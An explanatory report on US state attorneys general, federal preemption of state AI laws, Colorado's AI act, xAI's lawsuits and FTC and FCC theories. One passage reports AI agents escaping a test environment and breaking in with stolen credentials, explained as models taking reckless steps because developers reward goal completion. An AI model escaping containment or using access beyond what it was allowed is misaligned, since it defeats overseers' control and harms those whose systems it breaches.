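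Oklahoma's was the only Republican attorney general to rejoin when the attorneys general next wrote to Congress, in September 2026, so the recipient does not fully explain the party split. The request had also changed. In 2025 the signers asked Congress to leave state laws alone, and their December comment still told the FCC to let Congress decide what preemption, if any, was appropriate. In September 2026 they asked for federal regulation of AI development and a prohibition on preemption. A conservative could oppose a moratorium as an intrusion on the states and still refuse to endorse those requests.

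The wider program is probably the main reason for the low Republican count in September, but White House pressure could have had the same effect. None of the 2026 letters and comments repeated the simpler 2025 request to Congress. Doing so would have helped separate the two explanations.

Republican attorneys general still signed some joint letters to Congress. On 4 November 2026, NAAG announced that 45 state and territory attorneys general had urged Congress to protect children online. Democrats held 24 offices and the territories had five, so at least 16 signers must have been Republicans from the states.

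### Republicans outside the coalition

A missing signature does not show that an attorney general supports preemption. Tim Griffin of Arkansas signed the May 2025 letter but not the November one, yet he praised Congress for dropping the ban, Cohen Seglias reported. Oklahoma's attorney general did not sign the November letter but signed the much more demanding letter of September 2026.

Cohen Seglias also counted Florida and Texas among the states that had separately opposed preemption. But its evidence was a statement by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and the passage of child safety laws in Texas. Neither shows the state attorney general's position on preemption.

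Republicans who signed in 2025 did not reject federal rules. The November signers said states would look forward to "working with you on a substantive effort", as quoted in MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025). Sunday's office likewise presented federal protections as the alternative to a ban on state laws. Some of these Republicans might accept a strong national standard, as Weiser, a Democrat, would. But Weiser endorsed preemption most plainly in this correspondence, and no Republican argued for it in the letters.

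Derek Brown of Utah was among the Republicans who worked most with Democrats. He helped lead the November letter and signed the first FCC comment. Also in November, he and Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, launched a task force to identify new AI problems and develop safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Form Bipartisan Task Force To Support Guardrails Around AI* (2025).

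Cohen Seglias noted that the parties' campaign associations, the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) and the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA), sent no letters of their own before or after the November 2025 letter. For RAGA, taking a position would have meant choosing between the 11 Republicans who had signed and the 17 who had not. DAGA's members largely agreed, but a partisan letter might have made it harder to keep Republicans in the coalition.

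A technology company's donation to either party's association of attorneys general would link the company financially to those officials, but it would not by itself explain why one of them signed a letter or declined to.

### What the attorneys general now want from Congress

The September 2026 letter followed a series of accidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken in with stolen credentials. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged incidents involving their agents. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) gives the coalition's explanation that models learn to take reckless steps to finish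 a task because developers reward them for reaching goals.

The attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks. They wanted the government to lead the response to incidents and publish its findings, and people without a profit motive to make critical safety decisions. They also called for international cooperation to control the pace of AI progress and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They asked Congress to prohibit preemption of state laws and let state officials enforce the federal protections.

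The request for federal testing comes close to the argument, made by some supporters of national rules, that states lack the expertise to oversee the most advanced developers. But the attorneys general would keep state law and add federal oversight to it. Developers would have to follow the federal standard and any stricter state laws, and could face lawsuits from both levels of government.

Eight days earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had made a similar request in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a strong federal floor that states could exceed. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so the idea had some support on the right even though Republican attorneys general did not sign their colleagues'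 letter.

On 19 November 2026, House members put forward two plans for a federal floor. Trahan called for "floor preemption", and Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia joined Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in publishing an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. It would let the government fine violators and use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

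In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

According to its sponsors' announcement, the bill would leave states free to write stricter laws, as the attorneys general demand. The sponsors mentioned civil penalties but not whether state attorneys general could sue to collect them. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

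## How the disputed claims stand up to evidence and the courts

Supporters of preemption say a patchwork of state laws is expensive. The attorneys general answer that states learn by trying different rules. The administration has tried to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress, and courts are only beginning to decide how much of this is legal.

### What differing state laws cost

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. That is close to the figure David Sacks gave at the signing of Executive Order 14365, but it is a poor measure of the burden on companies because it includes nonbinding resolutions and laws that impose no requirements on AI developers. North Dakota, for example, extended its stalking and harassment laws to people who use robots, and Montana's Right to Compute Act limits the state government's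 power to restrict computing.

Two state laws strictly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other, and the best-known AI laws rarely conflict in this way. For example, a developer can satisfy the reporting deadlines in all three frontier laws by meeting the shortest one everywhere. More often, states add duties on different subjects. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in their layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). No other state's law forbids that disclosure, but a national employer still has to know about the requirement and change its forms, so costs can add up even when laws don't conflict.

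The total cost is uncertain. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include large technology companies, published a widely cited estimate that state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. It assumed that all 50 states would pass such laws, though only twenty had done so by late 2025, and it included each law's costs to businesses in other states. The figure is also a poor guide to the cost of AI laws, because privacy laws reach many ordinary businesses, while the heaviest duties in the frontier laws fall on a few very large developers.

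An independent survey of what companies have spent on compliance would be far more useful. It would need to separate the cost of following one set of AI rules, which a federal standard would also impose, from the extra cost of following several. A large extra cost for small companies would greatly strengthen the case for a federal ceiling. If most companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, the extra cost is probably modest.

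### Colorado's experiment with automated decisions

Colorado passed the first broad state law against AI discrimination in May 2024. The act covered "high-risk" systems, which made or substantially influenced important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's main duties. If a landlord used software to score applicants, the developer would have had to disclose how it trained the system and what risks of discrimination might arise. The landlord would have had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact and tell applicants that it was using the system.

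Both companies would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a practice harms one protected group more than others, even if nobody intends it.

The act was due to take effect in February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on how to amend it and postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* that the bill had broad support from both parties. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both the original act and its replacement.

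| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "High-risk" AI systems used in important decisions | Technology that processes personal data to produce predictions, scores or similar outputs for such decisions |
| Main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk management programs, impact assessments and notices | Notices, record-keeping and rights for consumers |
| Regulated industries | Few or weak accommodations | Accommodations for health care, insurers, creditors, schools and regulated medical devices |
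| Contracts | No special rule | A company cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes the new approach as based on transparency and consumer rights. But the replacement law is not lighter in every respect. Holland & Knight (2026) warned companies to review their AI supplier contracts immediately because of its new liability rule.

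Defenders of state authority see this as a correction, because legislators heard that the duties were too heavy and removed many of them before anyone had to pay a penalty. Critics can reply that companies had two years to prepare for requirements that then disappeared, and now have to prepare for different ones. Both accounts are accurate, but Colorado is a poor example of a policy experiment. The state never enforced the 2024 act, so nobody found out whether impact assessments reduce discrimination in hiring or housing, or what they cost in practice.

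Other states reacted to Colorado's text and in a sense learned from the debate about the law, though not from its results. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, which Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed. Texas legislators dropped most of the Colorado-style duties from their bill before passing it the same year.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the 2024 act partly to pressure from the Trump administration. Polis signed the replacement five weeks after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act and three weeks after the Justice Department joined the case. But legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, and both Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had criticized it, so the lawsuit probably affected the timing of the replacement more than its direction.

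Colorado could still supply the missing evidence after 1 January. Records of how many people challenge automated decisions, how many decisions change and how much companies spend would help other states decide whether to copy Colorado's approach. If legislators rewrite the law again before it is enforced, the critics will have the stronger case.

### The commerce argument and a case about pork

One ground that Trump's order gives for suing states is that their AI laws burden interstate commerce. This claim relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts have inferred from Congress's power over commerce among the states. It is called dormant because it applies even when Congress has passed no law. Under it, a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. Under a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, even a law that treats in-state and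 out-of-state businesses alike can fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2023, made the argument harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farms elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law with such large effects outside its borders was almost automatically invalid. All nine justices rejected that rule, but they disagreed about weighing a law's burdens against its benefits. The producers lost five to four, though six justices would have kept the balancing test.

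A state AI law that applies to products offered in the state resembles California's pork law. After *Ross*, a developer cannot defeat such a law just by showing that it ends up following California's rules nationwide. It could instead argue under the balancing test that producing separate models for each state is much harder than producing separate supplies of pork. It would need good evidence of that burden, which the public debate about costs has not yet provided.

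### The three xAI lawsuits

xAI has sued over laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. The company relies mainly on constitutional rights, and none of the cases has yet produced a ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law.

In *xAI v. Weiser*, filed on 9 April 2026, xAI argued that Colorado's 2024 AI act violated its free speech rights, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, which Squire Patton Boggs called the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order.

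The department used only the equal protection argument. It claimed that the act forced companies to discriminate, because they could avoid liability for disparate impact only by treating people differently according to race, sex or religion. It also said that the act permitted intentional discrimination by exempting systems used solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Cooper and colleagues noted that the department's complaint did not mention the act's effects on other states. The department may have chosen the equal protection argument because a federal statute lets the Attorney General join such cases, but it passed up an early chance to test the commerce argument from Trump's order.

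Federal employment law has long recognized disparate impact, so a broad equal protection ruling against Colorado could cast doubt on federal rules as well.

No court has ruled on either argument. Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the protection from penalties would last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the act or any replacement to make that request. Weiser's office scheduled a 26 October hearing on proposed rules, and Mills reported that month that enforcement remained suspended. The pause will probably continue past 1 January, when the new law takes effect.

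The case will have changed by then because legislators have repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination, which was the department's main target (Stateline, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). xAI may have to amend its complaint.

xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and also claimed that it forced xAI to speak. Bonta replied that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts that help consumers choose a product, which he called "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Courts usually give governments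 more freedom to regulate commercial speech than political speech.

The law requires less disclosure than xAI's language suggests. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the requirement as a high-level summary. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that an illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but could not search for a particular drawing. Such limited disclosure weakens the trade secrets claim, but it also makes the law less useful to the people it is meant to help.

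A federal judge refused to block enforcement while xAI's case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

Minnesota's nudification ban forbids companies to let users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. It took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of up to $500,000. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes it as a strict-liability law, so the state need not prove that a company intended or knew about the violation.

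xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban restricts far more speech than necessary. In August the Justice Department supported xAI with a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government comment without joining the case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department cited Trump's order and warned of harm to national security. It also pointed out that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part is broader than the federal one and could cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

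The swimming pool example helps xAI's free speech argument, since it suggests that the ban covers harmless pictures. It does little for the preemption argument, because a company could obey both laws by blocking the images that either one forbids.

Minnesota has strong evidence of harm. In its filing, the state cited the record of xAI's image tool, Grok Imagine. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after xAI introduced a photo-editing feature, including about 23,000 of children. xAI says it has "rigorous protections" against such images and has begun suing users who evade them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

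The department's filing may also conflict with Sacks's assurance that the administration was not pushing back on child safety laws, because Minnesota says it passed the ban partly to combat child sexual abuse material. The administration could argue that the ban is not a child safety law because it also protects adults, but the case shows that an informal assurance gives a state little protection.

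Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to block the ban, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the company was likely to win its free speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the ban on hold during xAI's appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is little evidence of the strength of either side's arguments. The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote on 4 November.

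Free speech victories for xAI would not give the federal government the authority that states lost, because the First Amendment also limits Congress. If the Ninth Circuit found that California cannot make developers publish facts about their training data, the disclosure duties in federal proposals such as the FRONTIER Act could face similar challenges. An appeals court ruling that a state AI law conflicts with an existing federal statute would be a stronger sign that the executive branch can displace state law.

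### The FTC's theory of accuracy

The FTC offered such a theory in July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. AI companies have led consumers to believe that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
2. A company may therefore deceive consumers if it secretly designs a system to pursue some other goal, such as an ideological one.
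3. Ordinary factual errors caused by technical limits do not count, although a company may not mislead people about how often they occur.
4. A company can avoid liability by telling users about the other goal, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.
5. Obeying a state law is no defense. If a state law requires deception, the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides it.

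The FTC applied this theory to Colorado's replacement law. A developer might be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way, so it might adjust the product's outputs to reduce that risk. The FTC argued that the developer could be deceiving users who did not know about the adjustment.

The fourth step weakens the fifth. If a developer can tell users that it adjusts outputs to comply with discrimination law, it can comply with both Colorado law and the FTC. Arnold & Porter suggested that the FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal ban, because companies may find such adjustments hard to explain fully. That argument is weaker than a claim that nobody could obey both laws, and no court has tested it.

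In their July reply, filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General, the attorneys general challenged the first step. They argued that AI outputs are never neutral, because developers shape them by choosing training data and adjusting models afterward. Developers also train models to refuse requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, and few users would call that deception. The attorneys general added that customers expect a product to be lawful. As an example, they cited a 2023 federal settlement with iTutorGroup, whose software had automatically rejected older job applicants.

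They went too far in claiming that adjusting a model to counter discrimination never reduces accuracy. Correcting unrepresentative data can make a model more accurate, but if a lender equalized approval rates between groups with different repayment records, its model might predict defaults less accurately. The FTC did not explain why an adjustment against discrimination would usually make an answer false.

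The legal objection is stronger. The FTC conceded that the statute it enforces does not expressly preempt state law, and the attorneys general argued that only Congress or a court can decide that a state law is preempted. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who commented on the proposal, told Stateline that its real effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". The FTC did not answer when Stateline asked whether any current state or city laws violated federal law.

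The statement was still a proposal when comments closed on 31 July, and it is unclear whether the FTC has since adopted it. A policy statement describes how the FTC intends to enforce the law, so even after adoption, a judge would still have to decide whether Colorado's law conflicts with it.

### The FCC inquiry and the broadband money

Congress has given the FCC power to override state rules that prevent companies from providing telecommunications services, and in a September 2025 inquiry the agency asked whether state AI laws do this. A state rule on the software that manages a phone network might, but a law that requires a chatbot developer to publish a safety plan does not prevent companies from providing those services.

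In their reply to the FTC, the attorneys general cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that the FCC could not impose its accounting methods on states setting local telephone rates. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" unless Congress gives it that power.

The FCC's question about wired networks came in a notice of inquiry, which gathers information and cannot change the law. To override state AI laws, the agency would have to propose and adopt a rule, then defend it in court. It is unclear whether the FCC has gone further on state AI laws.

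Cooper and colleagues noted that by 29 April the Commerce Department had still not released its list of "onerous" state laws, which was due in March. The order's broadband penalty depends on that list, so no state could have lost money under that provision by then. It is unclear whether any state has lost money since. Without a list, legislators cannot tell which laws might cost their state its funding, and some may avoid passing AI laws altogether.
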